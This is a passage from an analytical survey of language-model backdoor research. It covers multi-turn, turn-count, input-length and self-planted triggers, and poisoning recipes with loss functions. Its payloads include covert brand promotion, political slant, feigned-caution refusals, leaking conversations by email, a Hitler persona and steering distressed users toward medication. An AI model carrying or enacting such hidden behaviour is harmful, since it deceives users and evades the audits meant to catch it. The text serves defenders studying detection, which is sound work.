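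Microsoft published two warnings about hidden behaviour within days of each other in November 2026. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The other warning concerned Lazarus. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. That statement does not cover adapters, templates or poisoned training data.

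How reassuring is it to hear of no real case? That depends on how likely people would have been to notice one. Let p be the initial probability that a particular model has a malicious backdoor, and d the probability that someone would have found and reported such a backdoor by now. After hearing nothing, the probability is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

As an illustration, suppose p is 5%. If a common phrase made a popular model write gibberish, d might be 90%, and the absence of reports would lower the probability to about 0.5%. If the trigger were a rare string that only the attacker typed, d might be 2%, and the probability would still be 4.9%. For the Corvane backdoor, d would also be low, because each customer sees only a sensible recommendation.

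More testing gives only limited assurance. If 10,000 ordinary questions never produce the payload, a defender can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 0.03% of similar questions. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could still produce up to 300 payloads daily. If the trigger is a string that no ordinary question contains, even a million such tests would leave d almost unchanged.

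## Triggers that depend on the course of a conversation

An attacker can spread a trigger over several messages or tie it to how far the conversation has gone. A defender who tests the model only with single questions will not set off such a backdoor, no matter how many they try.

### Counting the places for a trigger

When a trigger has to fit in one message, the attacker can only choose what that message must contain. At turn i of a conversation, the input combines one choice for each user message with one for each earlier reply. Hao and colleagues write the set of possible inputs as a product of smaller sets,

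D(h_i) = D(x_1) × D(y_1) × … × D(x_{i−1}) × D(y_{i−1}) × D(x_i),

and an attacker can attach a condition to any of them.

Suppose the chatbot recommends Corvane only to customers who mention both Eastmere and a home office. In a five-turn conversation, each of these two partial triggers can appear in any of the five user messages, which gives 5² = 25 placements. The partial triggers are in different messages in 5 × 4 = 20 of these. With three partial triggers, there are 5³ = 125 placements.

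| Placement in a five-turn conversation | Two partial triggers | Three partial triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the user's messages | 25 | 125 |
| Each in its own message | 20 | 60 |
| Each in its own message, one of them in the last | 8 | 36 |
| Each in its own message, in a fixed order | 10 | 10 |
| Each in its own message or earlier reply | 72 | 504 |

The last row also counts the model's four earlier replies, which makes nine places in all.

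These numbers overstate the attacker's options, because a model trained on one arrangement often responds to others as well. The number of possible topics is a bigger problem for a defender. Testing each of 1,000 candidate topics takes 1,000 conversations. Even if order doesn't matter, testing every pair takes 499,500 conversations, and testing every set of three takes about 166 million.

Splitting the trigger across messages also keeps each message ordinary, so someone who reads messages one at a time would see nothing unusual. But the backdoor activates less often. If 2% of customers mention Eastmere, 5% mention a home office and the two are unrelated, only 0.1% mention both. In a service with 10,000 conversations a day, about 10 customers would get the payload instead of 200.

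An earlier attack, described in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), split the trigger within a single prompt, with one part in the instruction and another in the text to be processed. To prevent false activations, it also trained the model on examples that paired an incomplete trigger with a normal reply. A two-part trigger can be incomplete in two ways (only the first part appears, or only the second), a three-part trigger in six, and a k-part trigger in 2^k − 2. The paper warns that with too many parts, an attacker will struggle to prevent every false activation.

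### Two topics in different turns

Hao and colleagues combined two trigger scenarios. In one version, the user asks a harmful question about robbery in one turn and a harmful question about drugs in another. The backdoored model should refuse the first question and answer the second. In the other version, the user has a harmless conversation about banking before asking a harmful question about robbery.

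Each training set had 24,000 conversations:

- 2,000 poisoned ones, with both scenarios and a harmful final reply;
- 2,000 with only one of the harmful scenarios and a safe reply;
- 10,000 with other harmful requests and refusals;
- 10,000 ordinary helpful ones.

The poisoning rate was therefore about 8%, which is high for an outside contributor. In the version with two harmful questions, the first harmful question in each poisoned conversation received a safe reply, which also taught the model to refuse when only one scenario had appeared.

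| Model and scenarios | Clean model | Backdoored model | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, robbery and drugs | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, banking and robbery | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B, robbery and drugs | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B, banking and robbery | 3% | 93% | 71% |

For robbery and drugs, an attack counted as successful only if the model also answered the first question safely. When just one harmful scenario appeared, the backdoored Vicuna gave safe replies 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the clean model. TinyLlama's rate of safe replies fell from 95% to 92% in one version and 88% in the other.

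The last column shows the models after further training on 20,000 clean conversations, half of them helpful and half refusals. Vicuna lost 22 points in both versions but still exceeded the original clean model by 60 and 68 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the clean data in the attacker's own training set, which had already taught the model to handle such conversations well, so training on more of them hardly changed its weights. The further training data probably also contained few conversations in which both scenarios appeared and the model refused, and only those would have directly contradicted the backdoor.

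The experiment used only two scenarios and always put one of them in the last turn, so it covers a small part of the table of placements. Scoring also stopped at the reply that carried the payload, whereas Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) also studied how a backdoored model steers later turns in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*.

### Triggers as shares of a secret

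Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, compare a split trigger to secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret into n shares. Anyone with k of the shares can recover the secret, but someone with only k − 1 learns nothing about it. For k = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the height, while a single point is consistent with every height.

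In their attack, each partial trigger is a share and the payload is the secret. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on about 100,000 conversations, placing one partial trigger in each of the first two user messages. The payload, a fixed refusal, replaced the model's second reply. As triggers, they tried rare strings, strings found by optimisation, and two names placed before the messages as in a chat log.

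The training data also included examples with half the trigger and a normal reply, so that the model would learn to reply normally until both parts had appeared. These examples add to the attacker's work. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker supplies about 5,000 poisoned conversations and at least as many with half the trigger.

The table shows how often the poisoned models gave the refusal.

| Model, trigger, poisoning rate | Both parts | First part only | Second part only | Neither |
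|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare strings, 5% | 99.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, names, 5% | 97.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings, 5% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings, 20% | 99.7% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, names, 20% | 89.7% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 6.6% |

Mistral comes close to the ideal of secret sharing. The 75% for Llama-3-8B at the same poisoning rate greatly overstates the trigger's effect, because this model refused more than a third of requests with no trigger at all, so the complete trigger added only about 39 points. Llama-3-8B needed a poisoning rate of 20% to learn the rare strings properly, and even then the first name alone often set off the refusal. The difference in size between the models, seven versus eight billion parameters, is too small to explain these results convincingly, although Tong and colleagues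 suggest that smaller models learn such shortcuts more easily.

They then rearranged the triggers for Mistral without retraining it. These are the results at a 5% poisoning rate:

| Arrangement in the test | Rare strings | Names | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Order swapped | 69.8% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Second part moved to the third message | 67.9% | 54.4% | 75.6% |
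| First part used twice, second part absent | 18.9% | 0.2% | 75.6% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that the backdoor doesn't depend on the position of the triggers. The results of swapping the triggers' order support this for the names and the optimised strings, but moving one name a single message later nearly halved the success rate.

More surprisingly, the last row shows that one optimised string never set off the refusal when it appeared alone, but did so 75.6% of the time when it appeared in two messages. The model seems to have learned to refuse after two odd strings rather than after these two in particular. No training example paired a repeated string with a normal reply, so the model was never taught the difference. An attacker who wanted the order to matter would presumably need training examples that pair the strings in the wrong order with normal replies.

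Tong and colleagues also propose a defence called decayed contrastive decoding, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes.

### The same trigger in every turn

An attacker can also repeat one trigger throughout a conversation. This makes the backdoor more reliable, rather than more selective as splitting the trigger does. Chen, Ivanov and colleagues presented repetition in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models* (2024) as a way to cope with system prompts, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. An attacker who poisons training data usually doesn't know what system prompt the chatbot will have.

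Chen and colleagues report that an older attack on the model GPT-2 worked poorly when the input began with a system prompt. The trigger succeeded less often, and the payload appeared more often without the trigger. The trigger in that attack was a full stop, which could explain the false activations, since most system prompts contain one. In their own tests, they used the first sentence of each dialogue as the system prompt, which is a weak substitute for an operator's real instructions.

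One attack poisoned 2% of a set of 13,118 everyday dialogues used to fine-tune DialoGPT, an early chatbot model with 347 million parameters. Its triggers were interjections such as "haha" and punctuation such as "!?", and its payload was an invitation to visit a link. With one triggered message per conversation, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on average for interjections and 83.0% for punctuation. With a trigger in every user message, both averages were at least 99%, and the success rate of the weakest trigger, "!?", rose from 57.5% to 99.8%.

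Much of this improvement may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if any reply contained the payload, so a conversation with five triggered messages had five chances. If each message has an independent success probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^5.

For p = 57.5%, this gives 98.6%, which is close to the measured figure. A fairer comparison would test both models with the same number of triggered messages.

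The attack's success rate still reached 60% to 70% when the last trigger in the poisoned training dialogues was five to seven sentences before the payload, which suggests that the model connected the payload with distant parts of the dialogue. All four models in the study had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the results provide little evidence about how current chat models respond to system prompts.

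### The turn number

The trigger can be the turn number, regardless of what the user writes. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) built models that behave normally for eight turns and produce the payload from the ninth turn onward. A chat model doesn't receive the turn number as input, but it can learn to count turns using the markers that the chat template puts around every message.

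The attacker in this study supplies the code that calculates the training loss. During training, the code checks the position of each reply and, from the ninth turn onward, substitutes the attacker's reply for the original. The total loss is

L = L_clean + λ₁·L_punish + λ₂·L_poison + λ₃·L_entropy.

L_poison trains the model to produce the payload from turn nine onward, and L_clean trains it to give the original reply before then. L_punish lowers the probability of the payload's words in the early turns. L_entropy spreads the model's internal activity over more dimensions, which is meant to help the backdoor survive later changes to the weights.

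Lu and colleagues trained four models with at most eight billion parameters on dialogues of 2 to 15 turns. On average, the payload appeared in 98.10% of replies from the ninth turn onward and 0.04% of earlier ones. On two other collections of dialogues, the attack success rate was 91.7% and the false trigger rate about 1%. When the team trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B, without the two terms that protect the early turns, the payload appeared in about 94% of those turns.

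Later turns usually come with more text, so the model might have learned to respond to length instead. Lu and colleagues tested this on a version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Turn | Average length of the input | Replies with the payload |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,842 tokens | 96.9% |
| 9 | 2,975 tokens | 98.6% |
| 9 | 3,885 tokens | 97.0% |
| 8 | 3,842 tokens | 0.2% |

The eighth-turn inputs were about twice as long as the shortest ninth-turn inputs, yet they almost never triggered the payload. A further test suggests that the backdoor relies on the chat template to count turns. Replacing only the role names usually made little difference, but when the team rewrote the conversation in a different format, keeping its content and order, the payload appeared only 4.6% of the time. Rewriting every conversation also cut scores on a general knowledge test by almost half, even for a clean model, so using it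 as a permanent defence would harm normal performance.

Anyone who tests only short conversations is likely to miss a turn-number trigger, but it is easy to find in longer ones because an auditor doesn't have to guess a topic or a string. One nine-turn conversation on any subject would almost certainly reveal a trigger set to the ninth turn, provided the auditor recognised the payload. If 5% of a service's 10,000 daily conversations reached that turn, ordinary users would also see the payload in 500 conversations a day.

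The payload in the main experiment was an obvious one, a sentence announcing that the model was backdoored. Lu and colleagues also tried a subtler payload, in which the model shortened its replies to a single sentence from the ninth turn onward. GPT-4 rated these replies 1.9 to 3.3 points lower on a ten-point scale than those of the clean models. Users might well attribute this decline to the length of the conversation. Another version required both the ninth turn and a rare string, and its attack success rate was still 96% to 99%. This backdoor is much harder to find by accident, but someone has to type the string to activate it.

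### The length of the input

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the number of tokens in the input as the trigger and planted the backdoor through fine-tuning examples alone. The backdoor can respond to any input longer than a threshold, to a range of lengths or to one exact length. The poisoned examples are ordinary texts of suitable length, so they contain no unusual string for a reviewer to find.

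The first tests of this attack used classification tasks. On news articles with four topics, 90 poisoned examples led the model to choose the attacker's topic for 91.4% of triggered inputs on average. A clean model chose that topic 25% of the time, so the backdoor added about 66 percentage points.

A length trigger differs from a trigger word like "Eastmere" because clean data already contains long texts with correct replies, which contradict the backdoor. Adding 100 such examples lowered the success rate to 78.1% for an exact length, but only to 94.9% for a threshold. A threshold covers many lengths, so each contradictory example probably weakens only a small part of the rule.

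A transformer, the type of network behind these models, needs separate information about each token's position because its attention mechanism would otherwise ignore word order. To test how the model measures length, Wen and colleagues altered this information for texts of 30 to 60 tokens, below the trigger's threshold of 90, without changing the texts themselves. Adding 80 to every position number left the rate at which the model chose the attacker's topic at 24.2%. Doubling the distances between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding 50 filler tokens that the attention mechanism ignored had no effect. The model therefore responds to the distances between the tokens it reads, rather than to the size of the input in memory.

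The backdoor does not switch on at an exact length, because the model has trouble telling neighbouring positions apart. In a second experiment, the payload was to reveal the operator's system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. The model already did so for 15% of inputs with 60 tokens and 55% of those with 63, and did so for 100% of those with 67. It also revealed system prompts it had never seen in training, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt was present.

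A trigger based on conversation length can activate without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation to an attacker once it had grown long enough, then simulated ordinary users talking to it. The model wrote a correct email command in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The last figure comes from only 32 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 87%. The test counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation. Whether an email is sent depends on the software around the model, which may require the user's confirmation.

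Longer conversations usually have more turns, and these figures don't separate the effect of length from that of the number of turns. The model may have learned to count turns, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, or to respond to both. A defender would want to test long conversations with few turns as well as short ones with many.

Wen and colleagues also combined the length threshold with a rare string. At first, the string alone set off the payload in short inputs, even though the training data included 300 short examples that paired the string with normal replies. The model recognised the string much more easily than the length. The team fixed this by training the model on more half-trigger examples with lengths close to the threshold. Such examples therefore work best when they closely resemble the complete trigger, especially if one part of the trigger is much more noticeable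 than the other.

### A word in the model's own reply

Hao and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not control the model's earlier replies and placed triggers only in user messages. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, showed that an attacker can influence those replies indirectly. The user asks a harmless question whose answer is likely to contain a certain word, such as "dormant" in an answer about volcanoes or unused bank accounts. Once the word appears, the backdoored model complies with a harmful request in the user's next message. Neither user message contains the trigger, so a filter that checks only them can't remove it.

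The trigger word has to be rare enough that it seldom appears by accident but common enough that a natural question can bring it up. In three collections of conversations, "dormant" appeared in 0.02% to 0.19% of turns.

Each training set had 1,000 conversations. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 50 of them had the trigger word in the model's first reply and a harmful second reply. Another 50 had the same questions and harmful requests, but the first reply lacked the word and the second was a refusal. The remaining 900 were ordinary conversations. The matched pairs differ mainly in one word of the model's own text, so the model learns to depend on that word rather than on the user's question.

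Zhang and colleagues report success rates near 100%, but only for conversations in which the word had appeared. The chance that the attack works from start to finish through the trigger is

P(word appears) × P(harmful reply, given that the word appears).

For Mistral at a 5% poisoning rate, this is 50.5% × 100% = 50.5%. The table gives the same calculation for all four models at that rate.

| Model | Word appears | Success when it appears | Product | Harmful reply when it doesn't appear |
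|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.0% | 93.8% | 56.3% | 11.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 100% | 50.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 22.0% | 100% | 22.0% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | 30.6% | 0.0% |

By the headline figure, Gemma and Mistral are equally vulnerable. From start to finish, the attack on Gemma worked less than half as often.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the headline figure as the success rate of the whole attack. They say they chose test questions that would often fail to produce the word, because they also needed to measure what the model does without it. They then picked five questions by hand and asked each one 40 times, and every model used the word every time. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who types the questions, because that person can choose the best ones, read the first reply and try again if the word is missing.

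The five-question test stopped after the first reply, so it didn't measure whether harmful requests succeeded after those questions. Mistral's 100% rate comes from about 50 conversations, so the true rate could be as low as about 94%.

The headline figure would be badly misleading for a backdoor that ordinary users set off unknowingly. Suppose "dormant" in an earlier reply made the retailer's chatbot recommend Corvane in the next one. Even if this worked every time, the word would appear in at most about 0.2% of turns, judging by the three collections, and in even fewer conversations about printers. The attacker would need a word that the chatbot often uses with the intended customers but seldom with anyone else.

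The last column of the table shows that Gemma still complied with 17.3% of harmful requests when its first reply lacked the word, compared with 1% after an ordinary first question. Questions designed to bring up "dormant" seem to set off part of the backdoor even when the word is missing from the reply. The cause could be related words in the reply or the topic of the question. The matched training pairs should have prevented the topic from having this effect, but their first questions covered broad subjects and were chosen not to suggest the word. The training data therefore included no example in which a question strongly suggested "dormant", the reply lacked the word, and the model then refused.

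In all of these tests, the harmful request came immediately after the reply that contained the word. Zhang and colleagues do not establish how long the trigger lasts when other turns come in between.

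## What the triggered text says

The payload an attacker chooses affects how long the backdoor is likely to stay secret. Suppose 50 people see the payload in one day. If each has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, it is 0.5%. The chance that a reader reports the payload depends largely on what they would need to know to realise that something is wrong.

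| Payload | What the reader sees | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Meaningless text | Anyone |
| Needless refusal | No help with a harmless request | Anyone, unless the excuse is convincing |
| Unsafe compliance | The harmful answer they asked for | The person who asked, who has little reason to complain |
| False fact | A fluent, confident answer | Someone who knows the right answer or looks it up |
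| Slanted opinion | A reasonable-sounding view | Someone who compares many answers on different topics |
| Product recommendation | Plausible advice | Someone who compares many answers to different customers |

Many of the payloads described so far come from the top half of this table, partly because those payloads are easier to score. A leaked system prompt is also easy to notice, at least for the user who receives it.

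### Slanted summaries and brand names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built the first backdoor to exploit the many acceptable summaries a text can have. Whenever an article mentions a certain name, a backdoored summariser can produce a flattering summary that is still accurate. A backdoored classifier can't do this, because changing a correct label makes it wrong.

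The attack didn't require anyone to write slanted summaries for training. Instead, a sentiment classifier with fixed weights scored the summariser's output, and training adjusted the summariser to get the desired score. With x for an article without the trigger and x* for one with it, the loss was

ℓ = α·L_task(x) + (1 − α)·L_slant(x*) + (1/c)·[α·L_task(x*) + (1 − α)·L_opposite(x)].

L_task is low when the output resembles the reference summary, and L_slant is low when the classifier labels the output positive. L_opposite is low when the classifier labels it negative, and is meant to keep the slant from spreading to ordinary articles. α balances the summarising task against the slant, and c, usually 4, reduces the weight of the terms in brackets.

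On BBC news articles, the original summariser wrote positive summaries for 41.2% of articles containing the trigger. The backdoored summariser did so for 65.3% of those articles and for 40.3% of articles without the trigger. Its word overlap with human-written summaries fell by only 1.5 points, from 41.7.

The 24-point increase may overstate how positive the summaries seemed to people, because the same classifier was used to train the summariser and score the results. The summariser could have learned to produce wording that the classifier rated as positive but people would not. One "positive" summary reported that a "badass lion" had escaped from a park, and a text generator trained the same way used "fantastic" in sentence after sentence. The L_opposite term could also overcorrect. On a collection of patents, the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%,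 so the backdoored model no longer behaved normally on ordinary inputs.

Two years later, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, made chat-style models mention McDonald's. They had GPT-3.5 mention the brand while answering ordinary questions, then swapped those answers in for 1% to 10% of the replies in a set of 52,000 training examples. The attack had no trigger, but later backdoors use similar payloads. Larger models mentioned the brand more often than smaller ones of the same family. The attack worked better with an invented brand than with McDonald's, perhaps because the models had learned nothing about the invented one in pretraining. Some mentions were obvious, as when one model, asked for famous Swedish companies, listed McDonald's first.

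The same method produced refusals that a user could mistake for caution. One poisoned model declined to name the largest American state on the grounds that it couldn't browse the internet. Another declined to explain how aeroplanes fly on the grounds that a detailed explanation would require a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. A user might conclude that the chatbot was not very good, and would have no reason to suspect an attack.

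### A hidden instruction tied to a topic

Virtual prompt injection combined a slanted payload with a trigger scenario. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, defined it with a set X_t of requests that fit the scenario and an instruction p, the virtual prompt, that the user never sees. The backdoored model M should behave as follows:

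- if x is in X_t, M(x) is a good reply to x with p added;
- otherwise, M(x) is a good reply to x alone.

For the Corvane backdoor, X_t would be all printer questions from customers in Eastmere, and p would be an instruction to recommend Corvane. The attacker can describe almost any payload this way without listing the replies in Y*.

To plant the backdoor, the researchers collected questions about a topic and had a capable model answer them with the virtual prompt attached. They then deleted the prompt and kept the questions and slanted answers. A model trained on these pairs has to learn the missing instruction from its effect on the answers.

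The researchers poisoned 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open chat model with seven billion parameters. The virtual prompt was an instruction to use a subtly more negative or positive tone towards one topic. ChatGPT then judged the tone of replies to 200 new questions about that topic. The table shows how often the replies had the intended tone. The last column is for the model that wrote the poisoned answers, with the instruction included in its prompt.

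| Topic and intended tone | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, instruction visible | Backdoored Alpaca | Model that wrote the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
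| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

The backdoored model followed the hidden instruction more often than clean Alpaca did when given the same instruction openly. Extra training on the same questions with unslanted answers barely changed the tone, so the slant in the answers caused the effect. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to turn negative because the pretraining data already contained so much discussion of it.

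Positive slants look weaker in percentage points because the clean model was already positive about Biden and OpenAI. Of the replies about Biden that would otherwise have lacked the intended tone, the backdoor switched about 45% when the goal was negative and 60% when it was positive. The shares were 70% and 83% for OpenAI, and 24% and 58% for abortion.

The attack needed few examples. With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, 26% of the replies about Biden were negative. With 52 examples the rate was 40%. Going from 52 to 520 added less than five percentage points, probably because some questions can't be answered negatively, such as which president Biden served under as vice president.

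The backdoored model still behaved normally on other subjects. GPT-4 rated its replies to general requests at 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the clean model. On questions about Biden, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so rating replies on the right topic could reveal that something had changed. The researchers read the replies themselves and found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources.

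A second payload, a fixed line of harmless code, appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and never in the clean model's answers. It also leaked slightly into a neighbouring scenario, appearing in 3.0% of answers to Java problems. This payload needed about ten times as many poisoned examples as the slanted opinions to have any effect, possibly because the added line was unrelated to the problem and so gave the model no pattern to learn.

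*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker more control than earlier work by assuming that the company building the model is the attacker and can poison as much of the data as it likes. In more than 1,000 evaluations, triggers based on meaning were generally more effective at producing negative slants than triggers based on particular words. Both kinds had limited success in producing positive slants. The figures for Alpaca suggest that a high starting rate of positive slant may explain part of that difficulty.

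In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), a language-model agent chooses a trigger phrase that suits the topic and then writes the poisoned replies. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), poisoned examples about organic chemistry trained a model to mention the company NordVPN in its answers. A reviewer who searched the training data only for suspicious advice about internet security would have missed these examples. The brand preference that reinforcement learning spread in the 3D-printer experiment is also hard to recognise from any single answer.

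### Whether readers change their minds

The best evidence on how readers respond comes from chatbots without backdoors, and suggests that covert slant persuades far less than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's existing views moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion during everyday use had little effect. Open persuasion can last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. It can also change behaviour, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT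 was less persuasive when researchers had warned people that it favoured the opposing party. A backdoor with a political slant most resembles the covert condition, so it could alter nearly half of a model's replies on a topic and still change few opinions. This is less reassuring for product recommendations, because a customer who asks which printer to buy usually has no firm view to defend. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's advice shifts people's judgments even when they know it came from a machine.

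### A different character

A trigger can also change how a model behaves on every subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues point out in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that this behavior was already partly conditional on the prompt. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

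Adding harmless conversations to the training data made the pattern much more like a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. With 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%. GPT-4.1's rate with the prompt was 31.2% at 20% insecure code and 43.3% at 90%, compared with at most about 2% without the prompt.

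Nobody designed that trigger. As in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the clean data left the behaviour tied to features found only in the other examples, which in this case were the features of a coding task.

The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers moved the same questions to a maritime setting, the model gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on the three questions they highlight. Those rates are low, but the answers were about topics that had little to do with cooking, such as making money and relieving boredom.

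An attacker could use this kind of generalisation on purpose. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers to personal questions, with each answer consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography. A reviewer could read any one of the 90 answers, such as the name of a favourite composer, and find nothing wrong with it. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The trained model normally introduced itself as ChatGPT, but when a prompt requested that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

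Trying to prevent the change of character can make its trigger harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In seven of ten runs, the model then gave its name as Hitler at most 1% of the time when asked in the unusual format without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, it did so nearly 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Results varied widely between runs. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others.

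### Steering a conversation over many turns

Xia and colleagues studied how a backdoored model behaves when the user responds to its first triggered reply. They chose psychological counselling as the setting because a chatbot there is supposed to guide someone through a long conversation. The trigger was a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate", which a person in distress could easily write. The payload pushed the conversation towards treatment with medication.

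The attackers in this scenario are two people who contribute counselling dialogues to a training set. One plays the client and the other the counsellor, so they control both sides of the conversation. They have no access to the model, and they need the developer to accept their dialogues. In the simulated attack, GPT-4o wrote the poisoned dialogues.

They tested three versions of the attack:

- In the immediate attack, the model names a specific antidepressant in its first reply after the trigger.
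- In the scripted attack, it comforts the user, then mentions professional treatment or medication in general terms, and names a drug in its third reply. All three steps have to succeed.
- In the open-ended attack, it keeps steering towards treatment for 15 replies, whatever the user says. It doesn't have to name a drug.

GPT-4o wrote the dialogues for the open-ended attack in three separate roles. A planner chose the direction of the next reply, a counsellor wrote the reply, and a simulated client responded without access to the goal. The client could hesitate, object or ask questions, so the training data included many ways of continuing after resistance. Without the planner, the attack's success rate fell from 87.1% to 67.7%.

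The experiments used Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on two Chinese counselling datasets, PsyDT (4,759 dialogues) and PsyDial (2,382 dialogues). The table shows the results with 500 poisoned dialogues added. For the open-ended attack, the last column shows how often a clean model steered towards treatment when it continued the same conversations from the same points.

| Model and dataset | Immediate | Scripted | Open-ended | Clean model, same conversations |
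|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, PsyDT | 84.3% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, PsyDT | 91.8% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama3-8B, PsyDial | 85.1% | 56.7% | 92.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, PsyDial | 82.1% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 58.3% |

The immediate attack gives the clearest result, because the clean models never named an antidepressant. With 100 poisoned dialogues, it succeeded only 8% to 19% of the time. The scripted attack is a harder test, but it assumes the user roughly follows the script. Its first step also adds little evidence of a backdoor, since any good counsellor would begin by comforting the user.

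The open-ended figures need the most correction because they count any reply that guides the user towards professional assessment, therapy, a doctor or medication, which is often sound advice for someone in despair. Subtracting the clean model's rate leaves an increase of 8 to 50 percentage points from the backdoor. The 8-point increase, for Qwen2-7B on PsyDT, is especially uncertain because GPT-4o judged the backdoored model's replies on that dataset, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the clean model's.

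The backdoored and clean models differed most in the early replies. For Llama3-8B on PsyDT, the difference averaged 56 points over the first three replies and 5 points over the last five. The backdoored model kept steering towards treatment, but the clean model began to do so too, because it was continuing a conversation that the backdoored model had already turned in that direction. The comparison therefore probably understates how far the backdoor changes a whole conversation. Measuring that would require letting a clean model talk to the same simulated user from the start.

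The backdoored models steered more than the clean ones even in conversations with simulated users who distrusted or rejected suggestions. No real person took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would follow the advice.

Tests of ordinary conversations would have revealed little. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated the quality of the counselling on a scale of 0 to 3. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the average rating rose or fell by at most 0.13. The false trigger rate was below 0.5% for the immediate attack, almost zero for the scripted one, and 1.4% to 2.3% for the open-ended one.

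Xia and colleagues call the amount of poison small, with rates below 0.6% for the immediate attack, but they count only the replies that carry the payload. Measured by dialogue, 500 poisoned examples make up 9.5% of the PsyDT training set and 17.3% of the PsyDial set. Two contributors would have to write a large part of the collection to supply that many.

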